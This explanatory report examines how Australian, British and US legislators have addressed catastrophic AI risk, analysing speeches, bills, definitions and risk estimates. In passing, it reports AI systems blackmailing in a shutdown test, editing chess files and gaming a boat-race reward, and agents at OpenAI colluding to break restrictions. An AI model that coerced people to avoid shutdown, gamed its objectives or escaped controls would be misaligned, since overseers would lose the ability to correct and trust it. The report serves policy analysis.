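# Parliamentary responses to catastrophic AI risk in Australia and other countries

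## What legislators mean by catastrophic AI risk, and the tools they have

Parliamentary responses to catastrophic AI risk are the speeches, inquiries, bills and laws addressing the possibility that artificial intelligence could kill people on a mass scale, cause a society to collapse or drive humans extinct. Most date from 2023 or later. The European Union, South Korea and the state of California have passed relevant laws. Australia, Britain and the US Congress have mostly produced speeches, inquiries and bills that have not passed, so their effect is harder to judge.

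### The terms

Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on the scale of mass death or the breakdown of a society. Existential risk is the extreme case, the chance of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Few speakers distinguish the two. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) found that both campaigners and critics use "extreme", "catastrophic" and "existential" interchangeably. They would reserve "existential" for extinction alone, while the philosopher Toby Ord also applies it to a permanent collapse of civilisation and an inescapable dystopia.

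The legal threshold for catastrophic AI risk can be low. California enacted SB 53, its law on advanced AI, in September 2025. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an unofficial copy of the text, defines a risk as catastrophic if a model could contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A state official can therefore use "catastrophic" to mean a bad industrial accident, while a campaigner uses it to mean human extinction.

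General-purpose AI means a model that can do many different tasks, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Frontier AI means the most capable models at a given time, so the models it covers change every few months. Drafters often define it by a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which legal duties apply. A high-risk use is an application, such as hiring or policing, that a law singles out because of where people use it, regardless of the model behind it. A law about uses can leave the most powerful models unregulated until someone puts them to a listed use. Britain went further in that direction in 2023, when the government set out principles for regulating the use of AI rather than the technology itself, according to a House of Lords Library briefing.

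Superintelligence is AI that would outperform humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, but American drafters disagree about the details. The US Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, counts a system as superintelligent only if it works autonomously for long stretches towards broad goals, matches or exceeds people across most domains, and has some potential to alter itself in ways that could get round human control. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of Sanders and Casar's bill of September 2026, sets a lower bar. A system qualifies if it either matches human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks" or can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. A lawyer could argue that models already on sale meet the first of these two conditions.

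Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 independent experts wrote for governments, uses a strict definition, under which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. This would require a system able to undermine oversight, a tendency to use that ability, and a setting that gives it the chance. Some experts think the result could be human extinction. Others expect that systems will never have the necessary abilities, or that monitoring would catch them in time. The House of Lords Library also describes a passive form, in which people stop supervising systems that have become too fast or too opaque to follow.

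Hawley and Blumenthal's bill is much broader. Any one of seven behaviours counts as a "loss-of-control scenario", including operation "beyond the scope intended by human designers or operators", which arguably covers a shop's chatbot writing a poem for a customer.

### Three routes to catastrophe

Legislators usually describe one of three routes to catastrophe. The first is misuse, where people use AI for weapons or cyberattacks. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, gave the example of a campaign detected in September 2025 by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude (Parallel Parliament, *AI Systems*, 2026, a copy of the Lords record for 8 January). He called it the first documented large-scale espionage campaign to use AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. The case shows that people can misuse AI agents in this way, but not that such misuse could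 cause mass death. For weapons, Swoboda and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment by Urbina and others, in which a system built to find medicines generated thousands of potential chemical warfare agents.

A recent case bearing on loss of control appears in a press release from the office of the American senator Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (3 September 2026). According to the release, more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI worked out how to reach the internet, sent each other tens of thousands of messages and cooperated to break the company's restrictions, and OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. On the strict definition, this was a breach rather than a loss of control, because nothing in the account suggests that OpenAI could not stop the agents once it found them. The incident does make one part of the *International AI Safety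 Report 2026* look dated, because that report, whose evidence ends before December 2025, describes agents that lose track of long tasks and cannot adapt to obstacles.

The third route is concentration of power, in which a small group gains so much from AI that nobody else can check it. AAP's *Fears rogue AI could lead to ultimate demise of humans* reported a version of this concern from Andrew Leigh, an Australian assistant minister, in May 2026. Leigh worried that a government or corporation with machine intelligence far beyond the human level could gain "a strategic advantage so overwhelming" that competition, diplomacy and political correction stop working. No incident supports this concern in the way that the espionage campaign and the OpenAI breach support the other two. California's definition of catastrophic risk also omits it, covering only weapons, unsupervised criminal conduct by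 a model, and escape from control. Concentration of power seems to come up more in political speech than in the law.

### How the issue reached parliaments in 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. Swoboda and colleagues think the simplest explanation for what followed is that ChatGPT drew interest and investment, which sped up AI development and so raised concern about existential risk. By February 2023, the Labor MP Julian Hill was warning Australia's House of Representatives about AI. In March, an open letter called on laboratories to pause training their largest models for six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium, a compulsory halt, if the laboratories would not.

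The text that politicians have quoted most is a single sentence published on 30 May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. It states that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories listed in the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Meta's leaders did not sign. According to a preamble quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), the statement was meant to "open up discussion" of risks that people found hard to raise.

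The sentence contains no mechanism, date or remedy. That made it easy to sign, and backbenchers could quote it without understanding machine learning, but it also means the sentence doesn't support any particular bill. Legislators have had to add remedies themselves, and these can be only loosely related to the warnings they cite. For example, a draft bill from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) quotes the pause letter and a later call by Hinton, Bengio and others to prohibit superintelligence, but proposes a moratorium on building AI data centres.

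Governments formally took up catastrophic AI risk at the AI Safety Summit, which Britain hosted at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including Australia, China and the United States, joined the European Union in endorsing the UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They agreed that the most capable models had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberate or unintentional, and were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. The declaration does not use the word "extinction" and is not binding. The countries resolved to build risk-based policies but acknowledged that their approaches might differ. In a parliament, the declaration is mainly useful for reminding a government of what it endorsed.

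The summit did lead to new institutions. In a written statement to the UK Parliament, the government reported the launch of an AI Safety Institute to test models and the commissioning of a scientific review under Bengio, which led to the *International AI Safety Report*. Later summits moved away from catastrophic risk. The Paris summit of February 2025 concentrated on inclusivity and sustainability, according to the House of Lords Library, and Britain did not sign its communiqué.

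### What each instrument can do

The easiest tool for a legislator to use is a speech. A member speaks, usually for a few minutes, and the speech goes into Hansard, the official record in British-style parliaments, but nobody has to respond. A question obliges a minister to answer, though the answer may be poor. Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI* reproduces an exchange in which a peer asked about superintelligence and the government replied that both its definition and its feasibility were still under debate. The reply gave little detail, but it stated a position that later questioners can build on.

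A short debate gives a subject about an hour and ends without a vote. In one on 29 January, Lord Hunt of Kings Heath asked whether the government had plans for an international moratorium on superintelligent AI (Parallel Parliament, 2026). A whip soon had to remind peers of the four-minute guideline for speeches so that the minister would have time to reply. Lord Tarassenko said that giving an intelligent speech on the topic in four minutes would take "a superhuman effort".

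Committees have more time. A parliament appoints a select committee of legislators to take evidence on a subject and report on it. The committee invites written submissions, questions witnesses in public and can usually demand documents. Its recommendations do not bind the government, but its members can get a minister to be specific at a hearing. In the UK, Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to put binding rules on the handful of companies building the most powerful models. In December 2025 the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, told a Commons committee that she was thinking about specific areas for action, not "a big all-encompassing bill".

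Members of an Australian committee who reject the majority's findings can attach a dissenting report, which parliament publishes with the main one. These reports are often the quickest way to see where the parties differ. There is no real equivalent in the House of Commons, where a losing draft goes into the committee's minutes instead. The government is then supposed to respond to each recommendation, within two months in Britain and within three for an Australian Senate committee, but it is often late. The responses "noted" and "agreed in principle" commit a government to very little.

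Any legislator can propose a law, but its chances of passing depend heavily on who introduces it. A private member's bill comes from a legislator outside the government and rarely becomes law, because it has neither guaranteed debating time nor a majority behind it. Sponsors know this and often use such a bill to show that a proposal can be written as law, or to make ministers explain their objection. A government bill has departmental lawyers, time for debate and, normally, the votes to pass, so whether ministers publish one is good evidence of their priorities.

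### Who controls the timetable

In Britain's House of Commons, government business comes first on most days, and private members' bills compete for a small number of Fridays. The government has less control over debating time in the Lords, where backbench peers can win time by ballot. This is one reason a subject can be debated there years before ministers want to legislate. The government also controls the timetable in Australia's House of Representatives, but it usually lacks a majority in the Senate, so opposition and minor-party senators can combine to set up an inquiry that ministers would have preferred to avoid.

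The executive does not sit in the US Congress and only members can introduce bills, so a bill from an individual senator is routine rather than symbolic, as a backbencher's bill can be in a parliament. But the majority party's leaders decide what reaches the floor, and committee chairs decide what gets a hearing. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill was sent to the Senate commerce committee on the day it was introduced, and most bills never get past the committee stage. In the European Union, the Commission, which is the Union's executive, has a near-monopoly on proposing laws, so a member of the European Parliament who wants a new AI law first has to persuade the Commission to propose it. The elected Parliament can ask for a proposal and can then amend, delay or reject it, but it has to agree the text with the Council, which is made up of ministers from the member states.

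### Framing, agenda-setting and Kingdon's window

Framing means presenting an issue so that one cause, harm or remedy stands out. In October 2025 Ken McCallum, the head of Britain's Security Service, presented autonomous systems that might evade human control as a matter of defending the realm, a framing in which expert testing by the state is the natural remedy. Sanders describes much the same danger as the work of "Big Tech oligarchs", and the remedy becomes a ban with prison terms. Names can also frame an issue, as when the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in 2025.

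Agenda-setting is the process by which an issue comes to be treated as one that government must act on. In *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption*, Signé (2026) stresses that attention is scarce, since policymakers face far more problems than they can take up, and some of those they do take up still produce no policy. Critics such as the researcher Timnit Gebru have long argued that talk of extinction from AI draws attention from harms already under way, such as bias and the loss of privacy. Swoboda and colleagues tested parts of that argument and found no evidence that such talk had caused the surge in AI hype and investment. Counts of speeches can help answer the separate question of whether it crowds other subjects out of a parliament.

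The American political scientist John Kingdon published the best-known account of how issues reach the political agenda in 1984. *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, by DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, describes its three streams: problems competing for attention, ideas and ready-made solutions, and politics, including elections and the national mood. Occasionally a "window" opens in which someone can join the three. Kingdon called the people who spend time and money trying to do this policy entrepreneurs. They need their solution ready beforehand, because most windows close before anyone has used them.

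The events of 2023 fit the model. ChatGPT supplied a problem, researchers already had proposals for testing AI models, and the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had a summit to host. But a window is easy to find in hindsight, and DeLeo and colleagues report complaints that studies using the model lack rigour and shared definitions of its main terms. Anyone who claims that a window opened in Canberra, for example, should give a date and identify a proposal that already existed and a minister who had a reason to take it up.

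### What the evidence can bear

A speech shows what a politician chose to say in public, but it is weak evidence of what they privately believe or what the government will do. Counts of speeches can show whether a subject is getting more or less attention, but they depend heavily on the search terms. A search for "AI risk" will return speeches about biased hiring software as well as bioweapons. Most people who appear before inquiries or make submissions to them have a stake in the issue or a strong view. A bill sets out precisely what its sponsor wants, although a sponsor who expects it to fail has less reason to make it workable. Lobbying records can show who met or paid whom, but rarely what anyone said.

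Surveys measure what people say when asked about a subject, which may be a poor guide to how they vote. Experiments can isolate the effect of a message by randomly assigning people to different messages, but they usually test limited exposure over a short time. It is hardest to show that a speech changed policy. This requires evidence that the speech came before the decision, that the decision used wording or a proposal from the speech, and some reason to think the government would not have done the same anyway.

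## Speeches by Australian politicians since 2023

On 6 February 2023, about ten weeks after the release of ChatGPT, the Labor backbencher Julian Hill told Australia's House of Representatives that students were using AI to cheat in exams and that their teachers were worried. He then admitted that ChatGPT had written that part of his speech, *Action by governments to grapple with the impact of AGI* (Hill, 2023). ChatGPT also wrote the next part, about how Australia might be affected by artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks.

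### What Hill argued and what the press reported

Hill's stunt of having ChatGPT write part of the speech got it into newspapers abroad. The Taipei Times opened its report with the stunt and Hill's warning of "mass destruction", then listed five dangers he had raised: student cheating, job losses, discrimination, disinformation and uncontrollable military applications. The first four appear in the passages that ChatGPT wrote. The report later included some of Hill's own warnings about losing control of AGI, but not the reasoning that led him to ask for an inquiry.

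ChatGPT's account of the risks covered jobs, biased hiring and lending, legal responsibility, cyberattacks and disinformation, but not mass death or extinction. Hill added the catastrophic risks himself after a summer of talking to researchers, and credited an article by the economist Wim Naudé and Otto Barten, a campaigner on existential risk.

He sorted the plausible risks of AGI into disruptive, catastrophic and existential. He defined only "existential", in the usual way, and conceded that the word "sounds and is inherently alarmist". He thought the other two were easy to imagine. Much of the speech then went through policy areas one at a time, pairing a benefit with a danger. He said AGI might find cures for diseases, or it might decide that eliminating "the ill and the aged" was the best way to meet a health system's goals. A system coordinating road traffic could make driving safer,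 but someone could hack it and take over every networked car at once. In defence, he said, an enemy with AGI could conquer Australia or destroy its society.

Hill did not say which example belonged in which class, and several do not require AGI. Hackers could attack a traffic network that runs on ordinary software, and the deepfakes he mentioned were already online. His one-sentence health example is the clearest case of a machine pursuing the wrong goal.

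Hill's case for urgency is better, because it doesn't depend on the examples or on any probability. Nobody knows when AGI will arrive, or whether it will. But countries have spent decades trying to agree on nuclear weapons and climate change, and Hill expected agreement on AGI to be about as hard. If preparing for AGI could take longer than developing it, governments have to start before the evidence is conclusive. Hill asked for study before rules, which partly avoids the objection that there is little point in negotiating over a machine whose design nobody knows. He suggested a white paper, an expert or parliamentary inquiry, a standing commission like the one on climate change, an international effort led by Australia, or some combination of these, preferably starting that year. The questions he wanted answered included how likely AGI was.

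### Leigh's case, from populists to incentives

Andrew Leigh, an economist and the Labor assistant minister, was writing about extinction before ChatGPT existed. His 2021 book linked extinction to political extremism, and he repeated its best-known number in a 2023 speech in Melbourne. He summarises the argument in the Lowy Institute's *What's the worst that could happen*.

Leigh starts from the claim that people have built, or may soon build, technologies that could end the species, such as nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and machines smarter than their makers. He cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that the chance of this happening in the next century is one in six. He compares this to playing Russian roulette once a century, and calculates that humanity would have a five in six chance of dying out within a thousand years. Extinction would prevent some 30 million future generations,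 compared with about 10,000 that have lived so far.

Leigh argues that populists make all of these dangers worse because they scorn the experts, institutions and international agreements that could reduce them. He counted five times as many populist leaders in office as in 1990, and thought an agreement on AI safety would probably be impossible "if the populists run the show". His remedies therefore include well-paid jobs in towns hit by technological change and a fairer education system, as well as tighter security for DNA synthesis and taking nuclear missiles off hair-trigger alert.

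The link from populism to AI looks weak. Leigh's evidence is Donald Trump's withdrawal from the Iran nuclear deal and the Paris climate accord, and the handling of Covid, none of which involves AI. Since then Josh Hawley and Bernie Sanders, both often called populists, have written some of the strictest AI bills in the US Congress.

By May 2026, Leigh had dropped populism from his argument. In that year's Giblin Lecture to the Tasmanian branch of the Economic Society, *The economics of human extinction* (Australian Treasury, 2026), he blamed incentives instead.

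The first premise is that extinction is a different kind of loss from a war or a recession. Leigh writes a society's welfare as W = E ∫₀^∞ e^(−ρt) u(c_t) S_t dt. This is the expected sum of the benefit people get from their consumption, u(c), at every future moment, with later moments discounted at the rate ρ. The survival term S equals 1 while humanity exists and 0 afterwards. A war lowers c for some years before it recovers, but extinction sets S to zero permanently, which removes all later benefits from the sum.

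The second premise is that avoiding this is worth a lot of money, even to people who don't care about future generations. Economists value a life by what people will pay to avoid a small risk of death. Someone who would pay $5,000 to avoid a 1-in-1,000 chance of dying values their life, in this sense, at $5 million. Leigh cites the economist Charles Jones, who applied this method to AI. Some versions of Jones's model justify spending 1 per cent of GDP every year on reducing the risk, and the baseline version justifies spending more than 8 per cent.

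People who care about future generations still have to decide how much to discount future lives. At 5 per cent a year, one life today counts as much as about 39 billion lives 500 years from now. Leigh thinks most people would reject that conclusion, and therefore reject ordinary discount rates for questions of survival.

His last premise is that nobody has enough reason to pay for the protection. The risk rises with A, the stock of dangerous capability, and falls with D, the capacity to defend against it. A company that builds a more powerful model keeps much of the profit, while the benefits of a safer one go largely to rivals and people not yet born. Each country would prefer the others to pay, and a government that prevents a disaster cannot show voters what it prevented. Without intervention, A will therefore tend to grow faster than D.

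This is a better argument than the one about populism, since it explains why governments of any kind, including Leigh's own, might do too little. Leigh was vaguer about what they should do. He suggested slowing or closely watching recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their successors, and building "wise AI" that recognises when it is unsure. He thought Australia should specialise, perhaps in biosecurity or in evaluating models. He proposed no law and said he was not advocating a single policy. AAP pointed out that the government had planned mandatory guardrails for AI and then backed away from them, and that Leigh was among the senior Labor figures who had wanted light regulation. Wanting light rules for ordinary software is consistent with wanting tight control of the most powerful models, but Leigh didn't specify in the lecture what that control would be.

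### What one in six means

Ord published the one-in-six estimate in his 2020 book *The Precipice*. If the chance of catastrophe is the same every year, p, then the chance of avoiding one for a century is (1 − p)^100. Setting this equal to 5/6 gives a p of about 0.18 per cent, or 1 in 549, which is a little over half the yearly chance of a house fire, which Leigh puts at 1 in 300. Over a three-year Australian parliament, the risk is about half of one per cent, so a government that ignored it would almost certainly finish its term without a catastrophe.

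Leigh's thousand-year calculation assumes, for simplicity, that the risk stays at one in six every century, which leaves a 16 per cent chance of surviving all ten. Ord doesn't expect the risk to stay constant. In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, he describes "existential security", a state in which people have reduced the risk and keep it low. If they achieve that, later centuries would not carry a one-in-six risk.

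AI accounts for more than half of Ord's one-in-six total. He put the risk from unaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals differ from those of people, at 1 in 10 over the century, or about 0.105 per cent a year at a constant rate. He put the risk from pandemics at 1 in 30, and from nuclear war and climate change at 1 in 1,000 each. If the AI risk were zero, and the other risks were independent of it, the total would fall to about 7 per cent. Anyone who rejects Ord's figure for AI therefore has to reject his total too.

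Leigh also applied Ord's one-in-six estimate to extinction alone. He defined extinction in his lecture as the complete loss of the species, with "No survivors, no recovery, no second act", and then gave one in six as the odds of "such a catastrophe". Ord's estimate was for existential catastrophe, which he defines more broadly than extinction, so his figure for extinction would have to be lower.

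### Can anyone use a number like this?

The data scientist Steven Stern responded to Leigh's Melbourne speech in *Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction* (2023). Anyone can check a weather forecaster's one-in-six chances of rain by seeing whether it rained after about a sixth of those forecasts, but no one can check an estimate of extinction risk this way. Stern accepted that Ord's numbers could rank the dangers by likelihood, though he would have ranked AI much lower. He saw no basis for thinking the numbers themselves were right. He suspected that one in six is persuasive mostly because of how it feels, since people might ignore 1 in 100 and dismiss 1 in 3 as raving.

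Asteroid strikes are one of the few risks with something like a track record, because scientists can count past impacts on the Moon. Stern cites a French scientist, Jean-Marc Salotti, who used this method to put the chance of an extinction-level strike in the next century at about 1 in 300 million. Ord's estimate was 1 in a million, about 300 times higher. Such a large gap on the best-understood risk is a reason to doubt the estimates for the others, although Ord stressed that his asteroid estimate was very uncertain.

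Ord cautions that his estimates show the right order of magnitude, but that each could easily be three times too high or too low. In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, a researcher writing as MichaelA found even this surprisingly precise for such a topic. A commenter replied that Ord had mostly rounded to powers of ten, so a factor of three is the size of the rounding. On this reading, the margin describes how far new information might shift Ord's estimates, and nobody can call it accurate or inaccurate. MichaelA also couldn't tell whether the AI figure covered only systems that seize power or also people who misuse obedient ones.

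Ord's estimate for AI ranges from about 1 in 30 to nearly 1 in 3, and people who use his numbers tend to forget that range. The Academy of the Social Sciences in Australia's *What's the Worst That Could Happen*, a page about Leigh's book, uses one in six to compare extinction with everyday causes of death and gets a ratio of 15. With Ord's margin of error, the ratio could be from about 5 to 45.

Leigh's second source is a survey by Katja Grace and colleagues of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Depending on the wording, the median answer was a 5 or 10 per cent chance of extinction or of a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. On the morning of the lecture, in the Australian Treasury's *Interview with Ryk Goddard, Hobart Breakfast, ABC Radio* (2026), Leigh described this as a chance of around 5 per cent that superintelligence "ends the world", and said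 he wouldn't get on a plane with a 5 per cent chance of crashing. However, airline crash rates can be calculated from records, whereas the researchers were guessing. Their guesses would be stronger evidence if they were independent of one another and of Ord's. As MichaelA noted, estimates that agree with Ord's might mean that he is about right, or that other people have anchored on him.

Leigh's best reply is that the decision doesn't require a reliable estimate of the risk. People pay to prevent disasters that are less likely than not, and Ord argues in his book that a sceptic who put the AI risk at 1 in 100 should still treat it as a global priority. The argument seems right for cheap measures such as research and model testing, which would be worth having at 1 in 10 or at 1 in 100. It helps much less in deciding whether to halt a technology that might also cure diseases. Leigh cites a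 model by the economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner in which people would sometimes prefer never to develop transformative AI, but that result depends on the model's inputs, including the probability of catastrophe.

Leigh used the same one-in-six estimate in 2021, 2023 and 2026, although AI changed enormously over that time. Ord said in 2024 that none of his estimates had moved far. He called the picture on AI mixed because companies were competing harder but governments had started to pay attention. He thought it very important that language models are not inherently agents, but expected people to turn them into agents, which they have since done.

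### A minister's version

Leigh thanked Ord and Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for technology, for comments on drafts of the lecture. Charlton made a quite different case in his own speech on AI safety, *AI Safety Forum*, which he gave in Sydney in July 2026. He argued that safety, which he called "the enabler" of the AI opportunity, helps the industry to grow because public trust in AI is low and people won't adopt technology they distrust.

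Charlton's argument is convenient for a minister, who can put it to colleagues without asking them to give up any investment. It works well for what he called the first horizon of AI safety, which covers chatbots that expose children to harm, unsafe medical software and automated welfare decisions that nobody can explain. People notice these problems and lose trust. The argument works less well for the second horizon, which includes help with biological weapons and systems that pursue goals their makers never intended. The prospect of a catastrophe puts few customers off, and lost trust would be a minor problem after one. Charlton's argument is also hard to reconcile with Leigh's. If safety were so good for business, companies would supply plenty of it without pressure, and Leigh's main point is that they don't.

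For the second horizon, Charlton relied on reasoning closer to Hill's, that governments have to respond to risks they "cannot yet fully evidence" because proof may come too late. He gave three examples of AI acting in ways people had not intended. In 2016, a system that OpenAI had trained on a boat-racing game circled a lagoon hitting targets because this scored more points than finishing the race. In 2025, a leading model that was losing at chess edited the files recording the position of the pieces, which forced its opponent to resign. In a test by an AI company, a model running a fictional firm's email learned that an executive meant to shut it down and was having an affair, and it resorted to blackmail in 96 per cent of trials.

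Charlton said that the blackmail test was artificial and that nobody had seen such behaviour in the real world. He found it reassuring that testers were finding these problems while models were still in the lab. The agents' breach at OpenAI, which Sanders publicised two months later, makes this less reassuring.

He said the defining question was whether humans remain in control of what AI does, and he didn't use the words "extinction" or "existential". This framing lets a government take loss of control seriously without taking a position on how severe the consequences could be.

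The government's main answer is the Australian AI Safety Institute, which was already testing frontier models in its first month. The institute also works with its British and Canadian counterparts and advises regulators, but it has no power to regulate. One of its projects studies what can go wrong when thousands of AI agents interact, even if each agent follows its own rules. Charlton compared AI to aircraft, which can't fly without a certificate of airworthiness, and said unaligned systems should not get into critical infrastructure. Existing regulators can enforce the laws of their own sectors, such as medical devices, but Charlton did not name anyone who could stop a frontier model from being used.

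### Chaney's list, and what followed the speeches

Kate Chaney, an independent MP from Western Australia, had called for such an institute eight months earlier. Her discussion paper, *The case for an Australian AI Safety Institute* (Chaney, 2025), lists six risks from AI: deepfakes, loss of privacy, damage to children's critical thinking, job losses, chatbots that encourage suicidal thoughts and, last, "potentially longer-term existential threats to humankind". She complained that safety institutes overseas tend to concentrate on "catastrophic but unlikely scenarios", although current harms come from tools already in use. She wanted the Australian institute to cover both, by testing whether new models could help to create chemical weapons and monitoring whether AI was playing a part in more suicides.

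Chaney argues that AI changes faster than officials can follow, so the government should employ people who understand it, whichever risk turns out to matter. Her argument doesn't depend on extinction being likely, or even possible, so a member who dismisses talk of extinction could still vote for her proposal, which is an advantage over Leigh's approach. The drawback is that a small institute has to divide its time between chemical weapons and biased loan software. Chaney's own bill dealt with an existing harm by making it an offence to download AI tools designed to generate child sexual abuse material.

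The institute that Charlton described closely resembles the one she asked for, with three similar functions and no regulatory powers. This is weak evidence that she influenced it, because by her own account the government had already endorsed the idea, and every other member of the international network except Kenya had an institute that Australia could copy. The government also released its National AI Plan in December 2025, within weeks of her paper, so the paper had very little time to shape the plan.

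The Senate set up an inquiry about a year after Hill called for one, but the extinction statement and the Bletchley summit came in between, and either is more likely to have prompted it. Leigh told a radio interviewer that politicians don't talk about extinction very much, and there is little sign that he has changed this. His lecture did prompt a newspaper column, *Weakness of economics of extinction* (Hull, 2026), nearly eight weeks later.

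Of the four politicians, Charlton, who is responsible for AI policy, said the least about extinction, and Leigh, whose portfolio is productivity, said the most, though with so few people this could easily be chance. Three of them belong to Labor and Chaney is an independent, so they are a poor guide to opinion in the Coalition, the Greens or One Nation. The only opposition comment in Hill's speech came from the member for Hinkler, who called out "Not at all" when Hill said that his side believed in listening to the science.

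## Debates on superintelligence in the House of Lords

Almost no one challenged Hill, Leigh and Charlton when they made their cases. In Britain's unelected upper chamber, the House of Lords, peers debated superintelligence with each other and with ministers four times between 8 January and 3 February 2026. They raised most of the arguments for and against stopping its development, though often in only a sentence or two.

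### Four occasions in four weeks

Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative, opened the first debate on 8 January. His question quoted a warning from Ken McCallum, the head of the Security Service (MI5), about AI systems that "may evade human oversight and control". According to Hansard (2026), Fairfax wanted the government to recognise publicly that superintelligence threatens humanity with extinction, to prevent its development in Britain, and to champion an international agreement to prohibit it. Eleven other peers spoke before Lord Leong, a government whip, replied for ministers.

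McCallum had been more careful than Fairfax. The House of Lords Library briefing for the debate quotes the longer passage from McCallum's October 2025 speech, in which he acknowledged "the risk of hype and scaremongering", said he was not forecasting "Hollywood movie scenarios" and described himself as broadly a tech optimist. Fairfax told peers that superintelligent machines would not let anyone unplug them, and cited the film *Ex Machina*.

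On 26 January, in an exchange reproduced on Parallel Parliament, the Labour peer Lord Hunt of Kings Heath asked how ministers planned to regulate superintelligence. Three days later he led a debate on whether they would propose an international moratorium on developing it. On 3 February Baroness Berger, also Labour, asked when the government expected superintelligence to arrive and how it would affect the country. Baroness Foster, a former first minister of Northern Ireland, spoke in both debates. She, Hunt and Fairfax thanked the campaign group ControlAI for its help.

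### The case for a moratorium

No single peer set out the whole argument. Pieced together from the speeches in its favour, it has five premises:

1. Companies are trying to build superintelligence.
2. Nobody knows how to control it.
3. Losing control of it could end in human extinction.
4. Countries could agree to a halt and check that others were keeping to it.
5. Britain has the standing to bring them together.

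On 29 January, Baroness Neville-Jones, a Conservative former security minister, took roughly the position of accepting everything about the danger but thinking a moratorium impossible.

### What the companies are building

According to Hansard (2026), Hunt told the House on 29 January that AI companies had made racing to superintelligence "their explicit goal", and that each was going faster because the others were. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, said many experts expected superintelligence within five to ten years, and Fairfax thought it could come as early as 2030. The companies' statements are good evidence of what they intend but weaker evidence that they will succeed, since a firm looking for investors has a reason to sound confident.

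The usual objection is that "superintelligence" has no settled meaning. Baroness Lloyd of Effra, a junior technology minister, raised it in her first answer on 26 January. Viscount Camrose, a former AI minister speaking for the Conservatives, made the same objection to the term AGI on 8 January, and warned that regulation would always lag behind capability without an internationally accepted definition.

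Lord Tarassenko, an engineer and crossbencher (a member with no party affiliation), offered a definition from Google DeepMind that grades AI from level 1, roughly equal to an unskilled person, to level 5, which outperforms every human. It grades narrow systems separately from general ones. AlphaFold, a narrow system, is already superhuman at predicting the shapes of proteins. Tarassenko put general systems at level 1 and expected the next generation to reach level 2.

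His distinction is useful for drafting a ban, because a ban on AI that outperforms all humans at any one task would cover AlphaFold. But it leaves open how many tasks a system has to master to count as general. A law could instead use a compute threshold, which is easier to measure but would catch some harmless models. Vagueness is a serious problem for the wording of a moratorium, but it is not evidence against the danger, since a company could build a dangerous system before lawyers agree on a definition.

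Other sceptics doubt that the companies will succeed soon. Baroness Bennett of Manor Castle, a Green, said growing numbers of experts thought language models would never reach human-level intelligence without some kind of physical body. Lord Ranger of Northwood, a Conservative, said on 3 February that most experts expected AGI between 2040 and 2045, if at all. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, told a group of parliamentarians on 26 January that worrying about superintelligence now was like worrying about turbojets in 1915, according to the law firm CMS's summary of the meeting, *Yan LeCun in conversation with the All-Party Parliamentary Group on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The first turbojet aircraft flew in 1939, so by LeCun's comparison superintelligence might be about 24 years away.

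Progress since January has favoured those who expect superintelligence sooner. In *Artificial intelligence update*, a statement to Parliament, the minister for AI reported that the length of cyber tasks frontier models could finish reliably had doubled every five months since late 2024 (Narayan, 2026). This is about a fivefold increase a year, and the newest models had beaten the trend. Models were also working for hours or days with little or no human help, so rating them level with an unskilled person now looks too low.

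### Whether anyone could control it

Clement-Jones said on 29 January that "no method exists to contain or control" AI that is smarter than people. Foster said this was because developers grow modern AI instead of building it piece by piece, so they do not understand it. Clement-Jones and Lord Goldsmith of Richmond Park, a Conservative, both cited a remark by the head of Anthropic that people understand perhaps 3 per cent of how these systems work. That figure is a guess, and control does not always require understanding. Doctors, for example, have used general anaesthetics since the 1840s without fully knowing how they work. The worry about AI, however, is that it might find ways round its safeguards, which an anaesthetic cannot do.

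Goldsmith and the Bishop of Hereford also cited the blackmail test that Charlton later described in Sydney, and made it sound more alarming than it was. Goldsmith said a model had tried to blackmail "its managing engineer", though the victims in the test were fictional. The bishop called such models "super AI", but they were ordinary commercial models.

Baroness Kidron, a crossbencher, thought that AI would escape control because people had "designed systems in which no one is responsible" and nobody could step in quickly. She cited a £240 million contract that the Ministry of Defence had made that week with the American company Palantir, and her proposed remedies included British audits and the power to refuse a supplier. If she is right, a moratorium on superintelligence would leave most of the problem unsolved. Her point doesn't weaken the case for a moratorium, however, because a system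 that nobody can inspect would be even worse if it were also more intelligent than the people trying to inspect it.

Ministers responded mainly by citing research. The AI Security Institute had tested more than 30 models, though Tarassenko pointed out that this testing relied on voluntary agreements with AI companies. The institute's alignment project would distribute up to £15 million for work on keeping advanced AI controllable. The government was putting about 33 times as much into its Sovereign AI Unit, which backs British AI start-ups.

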